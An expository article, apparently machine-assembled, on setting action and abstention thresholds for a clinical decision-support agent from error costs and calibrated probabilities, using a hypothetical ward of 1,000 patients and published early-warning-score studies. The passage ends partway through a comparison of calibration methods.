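# When a decision-support agent should act on a classifier's output: calibrated uncertainty, action thresholds and abstention

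## The decision to act on a classifier's output

A classifier is a program that takes the description of a case and returns a probability for each label the case might carry, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". In a decision-support system, an agent is software that reads these probabilities and chooses whether to act, check further, hand the case to a person or stay silent. The rule it uses to choose is called the trigger, or gate. The person who receives what the agent sends, often a nurse or doctor, has to spend time on it even when nothing is wrong.

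*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) formally describes the decision in four parts: a state the agent cannot observe (whether the patient will deteriorate), an observation (the patient's chart), an action, and a utility, which is a number for how well each action turns out in each state. An agent that aims for the best average result calculates each action's average utility over the possible states, weighting each state by its probability given the observation, and takes the action with the highest average. Simeone proves that such an agent needs nothing from the chart beyond those probabilities. A classifier's output is therefore a natural input for the agent, but any error in the probabilities feeds directly into the choice of action.

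### A ward of 1,000 patients

A hypothetical agent follows 1,000 ward patients a day, 20 of whom will deteriorate. This rate is realistic, since Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) put physiological deterioration at about 0.02 per patient-day in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*. For each patient, the agent decides once a day whether to page the rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to the bedside), ask a nurse to recheck the patient, or stay silent.

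Leave the recheck aside for a moment and suppose that the agent only pages or stays silent, with these results on a typical day:

| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pages | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Agent stays silent | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the agent pages, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it does not page, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of pages that are for deteriorating patients, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The 4 patients in the bottom left are missed detections, and the 49 in the top right are false triggers.

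Despite its seemingly good sensitivity and specificity, the classifier produces three false pages for every true one because so few patients deteriorate. Its 5% error rate applies to 980 people, while its 80% sensitivity applies to only 20. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 160 true pages and 40 false ones, a positive predictive value of 80%. On the ward as it is, raising that value to even 50% would allow only 16 false pages a day, which requires a specificity of 98.4%.

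Even a very accurate test can produce many false positives when the condition is rare. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that at the ward's rate of 2%, with sensitivity at 99%, a fall in specificity from 99% to 96% halves the positive predictive value, from about two-thirds to one-third. They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back reactive. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus, so her chance of having it was around 4%.

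They criticize the C-statistic, also known as the AUROC, which is the usual headline figure for early warning scores. It is the probability that the score ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, so it does not depend on how rare deterioration is. They compare two sample scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and detects 85% of deteriorations, but only about 11% of its alerts are true, and staff would face 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. They prefer the second, which has an AUROC of 0.88 and detects 70%, with 30% of alerts true and six alerts a day. (At 2 deteriorations per 100 patients, the six should be nearer five, but the difference between the scores remains large.) In the ward of 1,000, the first score would find three more deteriorating patients a day but produce roughly 100 more alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss a patient,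 which neither positive predictive value nor the AUROC takes into account.

Real early warning scores do somewhat worse than the one in the invented ward. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on the records of 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of which included a transfer from the ward to intensive care or a death on the ward. At cut-offs that gave each score a sensitivity of about one half, the best score, a machine-learning model named eCART, had a specificity of 97.2% and a positive predictive value of 17.3%, or about one true alert in six. The Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with a widely used electronic records system, had a specificity less than six percentage points lower, at 91.5%, but its positive predictive value was 6.3%, or about one true alert in sixteen.

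Those percentages are calculated per observation, based on whether the patient deteriorated in the following 24 hours. When results were counted by hospital stay, the same eCART cut-off triggered an alert in 20.3% of stays and identified 83.8% of the patients who deteriorated. Both 52% and 84% are correct sensitivities. The figure per stay is higher because a patient who is scored repeatedly has many chances to reach the cut-off. Comparisons between published figures therefore need to account for the unit. Positive predictive value can also differ between studies, even when sensitivity is similar. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a sensitivity of 51.8% at almost the same cut-off, but a positive predictive value of only 9.0%, about half of what Edelson and colleagues found. Different patients and different ways of sampling the observations could each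 explain part of the difference.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, built a gate much like the example's around the Epic index. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes three tiers: green for scores up to 30, yellow for 31 to 59 and red from 60. The project team first adjusted the tool because it fired too readily, then chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or the bedside nurse. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the system recalculates each score every 15 minutes, and that hospital deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% in a study of 23,132 high-risk patients. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that rapid response activations in this group rose from 25.3%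 to 37.5% of stays.

This index had the lowest positive predictive value in the Yale comparison. A before-and-after study cannot show how much of the fall in deaths the gate caused, and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* credits staff education and heightened awareness along with the alerts. Still, the result is a reason not to reject a gate for its false triggers alone, because its effect also depends heavily on who gets the page and what they do next.

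### Words for uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients to whom it gives 20% deteriorate. Simeone points out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if it ignores the observation and always returns the overall rate. On the example ward, that predictor would give all 1,000 patients 2%, which would not help in deciding whom to page.

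Predictive entropy measures how spread out a predicted distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so with two outcomes it peaks at 50%. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) similarly treats probabilities near 0.5 as a lack of confidence and probabilities near 0 or 1 as confidence. Risks of 10% and 90% have the same entropy, but patients with those risks would be treated differently.

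The belief state is the probability the agent assigns to each possible condition, given everything observed so far. If a nurse rechecks a patient and finds normal blood pressure and breathing, the probability of "stable" rises, and the agent bases its next decision on the updated probabilities.

Abstention means withholding a prediction or an action because the system is too uncertain. It is called deferral when the system also passes the case to a named person or a further test, as with the request for a nurse's recheck in the example. An agent that stays silent has in effect classed the patient as stable, but staff at the bedside can't distinguish it from an agent that has abstained without telling anyone. Kompa and colleagues argue that medical models need to be able to output "I don't know", so that staff can seek another opinion or collect more data. They found that four of the most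 widely cited medical models of the preceding years had no such mechanism.

Simeone treats abstention as another action and offers two ways to value it. The designer can assign a fixed penalty to each abstention, or score the final result after the person or larger system has dealt with the case. The second is harder to measure but seems the better guide on a ward, because abstaining doesn't protect the patient if a busy nurse never does the recheck.

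Coverage is the share of cases on which the system does not abstain, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the agent sends 50 of the 1,000 patients for a recheck and decides the other 950, its coverage is 95%. If it gets 19 of those 950 wrong, its selective risk is 2%. An agent that never paged anybody would have the same error rate at full coverage, because it would be wrong about 20 of the 1,000 patients. When a condition is rare, an error rate that counts missed cases and false alarms equally is therefore a poor measure of performance.

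### From the reject option to selective classification

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea that a classifier may decline to answer to C. K. Chow in 1957. It states what is now called Chow's rule, under which a classifier rejects a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection some amount in between, say 0.1. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.85, answering has an expected loss of 0.15, so the classifier should reject. At 0.95 the expected loss of answering is 0.05, so it should answer. The threshold is therefore 1 minus the loss from rejecting, here 0.9. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), adds a general relation that gives the error rate directly from the rejection rate.

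The simple version of the rule works badly on the ward because it treats a missed deterioration and a wasted page as equally bad. A patient with an 8% risk of deterioration is "stable" with probability 0.92, which clears the threshold, so the agent stays silent even though the patient's risk is four times the average. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that Chow's solutions were for cases where the underlying distributions are fully known, and no hospital fully knows them.

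*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, because similar cases have had different outcomes or because the model is too simple for the pattern. Or it may be novel, too unlike the training data for the model's answer to be reliable. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can detect ambiguity, though only as well as its confidence measure allows. Detecting novelty usually requires a separate filter that compares the case with the training data. A patient with a disorder absent from that data may well get a confident prediction of 1%, and a rule that checks only the probability will accept it.

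Chow's classifier had two choices, to answer or not. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, put a classifier in front of an agent with three. His program LookOut worked inside Microsoft's email software. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability p that the user would want to schedule something, and LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. Horvitz gave each combination of action and user's goal a utility u between 0 and 1, and compared the averages:

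Expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Expected utility of not acting = p × u(not act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(not act, unwanted)

Plotted against p, each is a straight line, and the point where they cross is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is the better choice. Asking the user adds a third line. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, and a question before a wanted action is usually a little worse than simply doing it, so the third line tends to be the highest in the middle. This gives two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. (If questions are irritating enough, the middle band disappears.)

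The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help does more harm. Users could set either the utilities or the thresholds themselves, though Horvitz observes that anyone who picks a threshold by hand has implicitly assumed some set of utilities. Several of his twelve principles deal with what happens when the guess is poor. LookOut withdrew a question that got no reply, and if it could not identify a date, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

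The ward agent's options of staying silent, requesting a recheck and paging correspond to LookOut's options, but LookOut could ask the one person who knew the answer, whereas a nurse's recheck provides more evidence that may still be misleading. LookOut's probabilities may also be unreliable, because its classifier was initially trained on about 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant messages, and in few inboxes are half the messages about meetings. The paper describes the design and includes timing data from several users, but it does not report how often LookOut was right or wrong to step in.

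El-Yaniv and Wiener returned to Chow's problem and adopted the name "selective classification". Their selective classifier pairs an ordinary classifier with a selection function that determines which cases it answers. They defined coverage and risk for the pair and asked which combinations of the two are achievable. In the extreme case, the classifier never errs on the cases it accepts. It can achieve this by keeping every candidate rule that fits the training data perfectly and answering only where all of them agree. With a finite set of candidate rules, the share of cases it must reject shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite set, there is no such guarantee in general, and for linear classifiers they give a distribution on which any learner required to make no errors must reject every case.

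All of this holds in a noise-free setting, where some candidate rule labels every case correctly. But two ward patients with identical charts can have different outcomes, so a gate used there will have some rate of error, and someone has to decide which errors to accept.

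## Setting the action threshold from the costs of error

Chow's simple rule assigns the same loss to every error, which we can fix by giving each type of error its own cost. Let C_FT be the cost of a false trigger, C_MD the cost of a missed detection, and p the probability that the patient will deteriorate. We again assume that the agent can only page or stay silent.

### Two actions

A page is a mistake if the patient is stable, which has probability 1 − p, so paging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FT. Silence is a mistake if the patient deteriorates, so its expected cost is p × C_MD. Paging is at least as good as silence when

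(1 − p) × C_FT ≤ p × C_MD

Solving for p gives the action threshold:

p ≥ C_FT / (C_FT + C_MD)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can set the cost of a false page to 1. If the hospital judges a missed deterioration to be 19 times as bad as a false page, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05, or 5%. Chow's rule kept the agent silent about a patient with an 8% risk, but that risk is above this threshold. The expected cost of silence is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52, while that of a page is only 0.92. The formula omits the ward's 2% base rate because a calibrated p already accounts for it.

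Each cost is measured against the right action. C_FT is how much worse it is to page for a stable patient than not to page, and C_MD is how much worse it is not to page for a deteriorating patient than to page. Rating the errors without comparing them with the right decisions can give the wrong threshold. *How do you feel?* (2023) surveyed people about the value of each outcome of automated hate speech detection. They rated a missed hateful post at −28 and a false flag at −17. Those ratings alone would put the flagging threshold at about 37%. But respondents also rated leaving an acceptable post alone at +36 and catching a hateful one at +18. A false flag is therefore 53 points worse than the right decision and a miss is 46 points worse, which puts the threshold at 53%.

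### Adding a recheck

Suppose the agent can also ask a nurse to recheck the patient, at a cost of 0.3, and that the recheck always gives the right answer. The expected cost of a recheck is then 0.3 whatever the value of p. Staying silent has an expected cost of 19p, which is below 0.3 when p is below about 0.016, or 1.6%. Paging has an expected cost of 1 − p, which is below 0.3 when p is above 0.70. Between 1.6% and 70% the agent should request the recheck, so the patient at 8% now gets a nurse's visit instead of a page.

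A recheck is worthwhile only if it costs less than guessing. The expected cost of guessing is highest at the 5% threshold, where it is 0.95 for both a page and silence. If a recheck costs 0.95 or more, the middle region disappears and the agent's choice is again between paging and staying silent. In general, the cost of deferring must be less than C_FT × C_MD / (C_FT + C_MD), a condition that Hu (2011) gives in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* and credits to earlier work by Pietraszek.

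Chow's rule is the special case in which both errors cost 1. If deferring costs c, which must be below 0.5, the classifier defers whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) shows that this amounts to two two-action decisions, one with a threshold of c and the other with a threshold of 1 − c. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action because both are above 0.8.

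The ward agent likewise needs accurate probabilities mainly around 1.6% and 70%. The lower threshold is just under the ward's average risk of 2%, so a small error there could move many patients across it. An agent that used only the average, assigning 2% to every patient, would request 1,000 rechecks a day.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) described a medical version of this scheme in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They divided the probability of disease into three ranges. The doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats without further tests above a "test-treatment" threshold, and tests and follows the result in between. They calculated both thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of treatment, so they did not need to assume that the test is conclusive.

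For a test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp that costs nothing in itself, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas that in the present notation become:

Testing threshold = (1 − Sp) × C_FT / [(1 − Sp) × C_FT + Se × C_MD]

Test-treatment threshold = Sp × C_FT / [Sp × C_FT + (1 − Se) × C_MD]

A recheck may also have a higher cost for some patients than for others, since a deteriorating patient loses time while waiting for the nurse. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets out formulas from Yao's theory of three-way decisions that let the cost of deferral differ by state. The table below shows how the ward agent's thresholds change when the recheck is less than ideal. The recheck itself has a cost of 0.3 in every row.

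| The recheck | Stay silent below | Page above |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, no harm from waiting | 1.6% | 70% |
| Always right, but waiting costs a deteriorating patient 2 | 1.8% | 23% |
| 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, no harm from waiting | 2.3% | 21% |

The lower threshold barely changes, but the upper one falls by about two-thirds. For a patient at 50%, a recheck that gives false reassurance one time in ten has an expected cost of 1.3, compared with 0.5 for an immediate page. If the designer assumes rechecks are infallible, the agent will therefore leave high-risk patients waiting for a nurse when it should have paged.

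There is also an error in the other direction, because the recheck is useful over a wider range of risk than the last row of the table suggests. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, objects that the standard derivation gives a test one fixed sensitivity and specificity, although many tests return a graded result. A nurse's findings are also graded, so the nurse can page only on very abnormal findings for a low-risk patient and on slightly abnormal ones for a high-risk patient.

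### Two meanings of "conservative"

People often call a threshold conservative without saying which error it guards against. The word can mean reluctant to act, as when Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, contrast conservative doctors with aggressive ones who intervene readily. It can also mean reluctant to miss a true case. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which applies the two-action formula to computer-security alerts, uses "conservative" to describe escalating uncertain alerts even when they fall slightly short of the threshold.

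A reluctance to act raises the threshold and a reluctance to miss lowers it. Since any threshold t corresponds to a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t, the effect of moving it is easy to work out:

| Action threshold | One missed detection counts as much as |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 false triggers |
| 5% | 19 false triggers |
| 10% | 9 false triggers |
| 20% | 4 false triggers |
| 50% | 1 false trigger |
| 90% | one-ninth of a false trigger |

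A hospital that considers a missed patient 19 times as bad as an unnecessary page, but sets the threshold at 20% "to be conservative", gives a missed patient almost four-fifths less weight than it intends. At a threshold of 90%, the agent would not send a page about a patient with an 85% risk, even though the expected loss is about 16 without the page and 0.15 with it, counting an unnecessary page as 1.

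*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates clinical care, recommends a "conservative default" of 0.9 for one of its confidence cut-offs, but only during a trial period when the system records its verdicts without acting on them. The default does no harm during the trial, but it would if a ward agent kept it after launch.

The two meanings coincide when acting is the worse mistake. Derner's *CATWAY*, a gate for robots that take spoken-style instructions, sets the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20 and of asking an unnecessary question at 1. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, or about 95%. The estimated probabilities may never reach a threshold that high. When Derner estimated them only from a vote among ten sampled answers, two of the six model configurations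 tested never carried out a clear instruction.

An agent with a third option can require strong evidence both to act and to dismiss a case. *Project Hermes* (2026), a design for health alerts from wearable devices, sends an alert above 0.70, suppresses it below 0.20 and asks the user in between. It describes these margins as conservative, and they do guard against both false alerts and missed ones, but the user has to answer more questions.

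### Where the costs come from

The ratio of 19 was invented, so a real ward needs a way to find its own. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which they can answer without mentioning utilities. A doctor who says ten has a threshold of 10% and regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. On the ward, the response team could say how many patients they would be willing to visit to find one who is deteriorating. If they say 20, the threshold is 5%. A guideline panel described in *Application of GRADE* asked its members directly for their testing and treatment thresholds.

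The thresholds health workers state can be much higher than those calculated from the harms of error. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of the probability at which doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis. The average stated threshold was 52.5% among 28 health workers in Rwanda and 25% among 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Calculations based on the likely harms of the disease and its treatment mostly gave 2% to 6%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that leaving one case untreated is as bad as giving 39 unnecessary treatments, while a threshold of 25% implies that it is as bad as giving three.

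One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in the Rwandan study, but lowered it slightly, from 2.9% to 2.0%, in the South Asian study, so regret can't be the full explanation.

A further study in the review inferred thresholds from what South African clinicians said they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The threshold was 3.4% for an unstable inpatient and 79.6% for a stable one. If ward staff think this way, a single cost ratio will be wrong for most patients, and the agent should use a lower threshold for patients who would suffer more from delay.

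Once there is a ratio, it can be used to score the whole gate. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced the usual measure, called net benefit. Vickers and colleagues write it as

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

where w is the threshold expressed as odds, t / (1 − t). This subtracts false positives from true positives after converting them at the chosen exchange rate. The ward agent finds 16 deteriorating patients per 1,000 and sends 49 false pages, and with a threshold of 5% each false page is worth 1/19 of a true one. Its net benefit is 16 − 49/19, or about 13.4 per 1,000, as if it had found 13 or so deteriorating patients without a single false page. Paging nobody scores zero and paging everybody scores about −32.

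A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold for the model, for treating everyone and for treating no one. The analyst doesn't have to choose a single ratio, because a model is worth using if its curve is highest throughout the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors might choose. In the prostate example of Vickers and colleagues, the model does better than performing a biopsy on everyone, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, which they consider too low for such an invasive procedure.

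*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) connects these curves to positive predictive value through a simple check: acting on a model's alerts is better than never acting exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. The ward agent's value of 25% is far above the 5% threshold, and even the Epic Deterioration Index, at 6.3% in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, is just above it. So a stream of almost entirely false alerts can still be better than no alerts if a miss really is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and if staff respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first.

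Staff may be unable to respond to some alerts at all. Suppose the team can visit 30 patients a day, and the agent has to raise its threshold to 15% to stay within that limit. The agent now acts as if a missed patient were worth fewer than six false pages, although nobody's view of the harm has changed. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) provides a way to calculate the net benefit that remains under such limits. In its simulated cases, having only three intensive care beds reduced the benefit of a hypothetical admission model. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of that benefit, but each false positive then carried a larger penalty. The calculation needs no live patients, so a hospital can do it before launch and compare the cost of more staff with the benefit lost by raising the threshold.

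### Alert fatigue

The formulas so far assign every false trigger the same cost. But a false page can also make staff less likely to respond to the next true one. This is called alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue when the source is a bedside monitor.

Clinical systems can produce large volumes of alerts. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites studies in which 85% to 99% of intensive care alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and a report of up to 1,000 device alarms in a shift. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them insignificant, and the center withdrew the system and rebuilt it with 75% fewer alerts. The same review reports that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of warnings about drug interactions.

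An override is weak evidence of fatigue, however. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, or 59.6%, but the most common reasons they selected were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Many of those would count as a sensible response to a page. (Whether the doctors then did these things is another matter.)

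*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had a previous prescription for such a drug and about 4% otherwise, so the overrides look more like judgments about the patient than reflexes. The override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so it did not rise as staff got used to the alerts.

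Most evidence of habituation comes from what staff report. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive care nurse described silencing a familiar alarm without checking the patient. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because the alarm was off. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The review warns that a one-time survey can't show that the alerts were the cause, and busier wards may have both more alerts and nurses who are more tired. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors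 in Hospitals* said that useless alerts didn't fatigue them because they had stopped relying on such alerts, so a lack of fatigue isn't necessarily a good sign.

If fatigue does make staff ignore true pages, its cost belongs in C_FT. If the ward's 49 false pages a day led the team to disregard one true page in ten, the team would miss 1.6 deteriorating patients a day, at a cost of 1.6 × 19, or about 30. Spread over the 49 false pages, this would add about 0.6 to the cost of each and raise the threshold from 5% to about 8%. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and override rates can't replace it because they count both ignored emergencies and alerts that staff were right to dismiss. Still, the calculation suggests that on a ward where misses are very costly, fatigue justifies a moderately higher threshold, but one far below 50%.

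For milder conditions, a false alert can cost more than a miss. *Project Hermes* sets the cost of a false alert at 5 and of a miss at 3, on the grounds that false alerts erode trust. These costs would give a threshold of 62.5% if the system could not ask the user. The designers assumed the costs and did not derive them from measured behavior.

### Whether such costs can be priced

Many clinicians would refuse to say how many unnecessary pages are as bad as one missed patient. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Hu adds that the cost of deferring is usually unavailable, even when the costs of errors are available, and he regards numbers supplied by the user as a source of subjectivity. He proposes a classifier that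 needs no costs and maximizes mutual information, a measure of how much its decisions reveal about the true labels.

A threshold implies costs for both errors even if nobody states them, as Horvitz observed of thresholds picked by hand. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that a 50% cut-off treats the two errors as equally bad, though it may look neutral. Hu's classifier also implies a cost ratio, which comes from the data rather than from anyone accountable for the missed patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% can't guide a decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low.

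This reply is sound, but it shows only that every threshold implies a cost ratio. It doesn't help decide which ratio is right, or show that the ratio reflects what people value. According to *The threshold model revisited*, doctors commonly act above or below the thresholds that expected-utility calculations prescribe. A doctor who treats only when the probability of disease is above 25% may be short of beds or afraid of blame, and may not believe that a missed case is only three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

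A team can usually agree on a range for the relative cost of the two errors. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, fixes the cost of one error at 1 and reports results for values of the other from 0.1 to 9. As the second cost rises, the threshold falls from 91% to 10%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* confines its interpretation to thresholds between 5% and 30%. A missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at the 5% threshold and about 2.3 at the 30% threshold.

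A rough range for how much worse a miss is than a false alert is often enough to choose between rules for when to act. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compared two early warning scores, and the more sensitive one sends about 35 extra false alerts for each extra patient it finds. It is the better choice only if missing a patient is worse than sending those 35 false alerts. A nurse who considers a missed patient as bad as 10 false alerts and a doctor who considers it as bad as 30 can therefore both accept the less sensitive score.

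## Making the probabilities fit to act on

At a cost ratio of 19, the agent pages whenever p is 5% or more. This minimizes expected cost only if the classifier's probabilities are right. Suppose the classifier gives a group of patients a risk of 8%, but only 4% of them deteriorate. The agent pages for all of them at an expected cost of 0.96 each, although not paging would have an expected cost of 0.04 × 19 = 0.76, so it takes the wrong action even with the correct costs and threshold.

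### What calibration guarantees

Simeone proves that this cannot happen with a calibrated predictor. The proof groups cases by the prediction they received. If 8% of the patients in the 8% group deteriorate, the average loss the agent calculates for each action matches the action's actual average loss in that group. Choosing the action with the lowest calculated loss therefore minimizes the actual average loss, and no other rule that uses only the predictions can do better. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the guarantee for every possible set of losses, so a hospital that revises the ratio of 19 can move the threshold without changing the classifier.

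The guarantee applies to groups rather than individuals, so the 8% group may include patients at 1% and others at 40% whom a better classifier would tell apart. In the extreme case, a calibrated predictor gives everyone the ward's base rate of 2%. An agent using it with a 5% threshold never pages, and its 20 missed patients a day produce a loss of 380, compared with 125 for the ward agent, which misses 4 patients and sends 49 false pages. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which models with reasonable average calibration had limited clinical value because their predicted risks fell within a narrow range.

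### Measuring the error

The first step is to set aside cases not used in training, since a model's probabilities are often too confident on cases it has already seen. These cases then need to be split into one set for fitting a correction and another for testing it, with all of a patient's records in the same set. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) built models that estimate whether an antibiotic will work before the laboratory results arrive. They fitted their corrections on one set of data, but used error on the test set to choose between them and then reported that same error. They acknowledge that the resulting figures are optimistic.

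The next step is to compare predictions with outcomes in a reliability diagram, which plots the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical one. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show that the classifier overestimates risk. When a condition is rare, nearly all the cases sit in the bottom left corner, which needs its own magnified plot.

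Suppose the ward agent's classifier gives only four different risks, with these results over ten days:

| Predicted risk | Patient-days | Deteriorated | Observed rate | Share of calibration error | Share of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,350 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.0054 | 0.0040 |
| 8% | 350 | 14 | 4% | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 40% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.0020 | 0.0044 |
| 90% | 100 | 86 | 86% | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
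| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 0.0092 | 0.0110 |

The last two columns add up to the two usual measures. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the patient deteriorated and 0 if not:

ECE = sum over groups of (group size / n) × |observed rate − average prediction|

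Brier score = (1 / n) × sum over cases of (p − y)²

In the 8% row, the gap is 0.04 and the group makes up 0.035 of all patient-days, so the row adds 0.0014 to the ECE. For the Brier score, the 14 patients who deteriorated add 0.92² each and the 336 who did not add 0.08² each. These terms sum to 14, and dividing by the 10,000 patient-days gives a contribution of 0.0014.

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but the two can rank predictors differently. The predictor that gives everyone 2% has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.0196, much worse than the classifier's 0.0110. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats the Brier score as a primary measure and ECE as a secondary one so that a constant predictor cannot look strong. ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. Simeone calls it a biased and inconsistent estimator and describes an alternative that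 plots the cumulative difference between predictions and outcomes without grouping them.

A simpler check is the ratio of observed to expected events, which *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* lists among the measures for clinical models. The classifier's predictions add up to about 292 deteriorations, but only 200 occurred, a ratio of 0.69, so it overestimates risk overall.

Ten days of data are too few to show whether the true rate in the row that matters most is above or below the 5% threshold. That row had 14 deteriorations in 350 patient-days, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 6.6%. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side of the estimate would take about 1,500 patient-days in that row, or six weeks on this ward (longer if the same patients appear on many of those days).

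Hospitals often can't tell from published studies how well a classifier is calibrated. In the review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, only 31 of 69 studies reported any measure of calibration.

### Correcting the probabilities

Three common methods adjust a classifier's output without retraining it. Two of them work on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above.

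Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, T. A T above 1 pulls all predictions towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also move all predictions up or down. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It fits a step function that never decreases to the observed rates, merging neighboring groups of cases wherever their rates are out of order.

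Fitted to the ward's data, the three methods give these results:

| Original prediction | Observed rate | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 4% | 5.2% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 40% | 30% | 38% | 29% | 30% |
| 90% | 86% | 93% | 87% | 86% |

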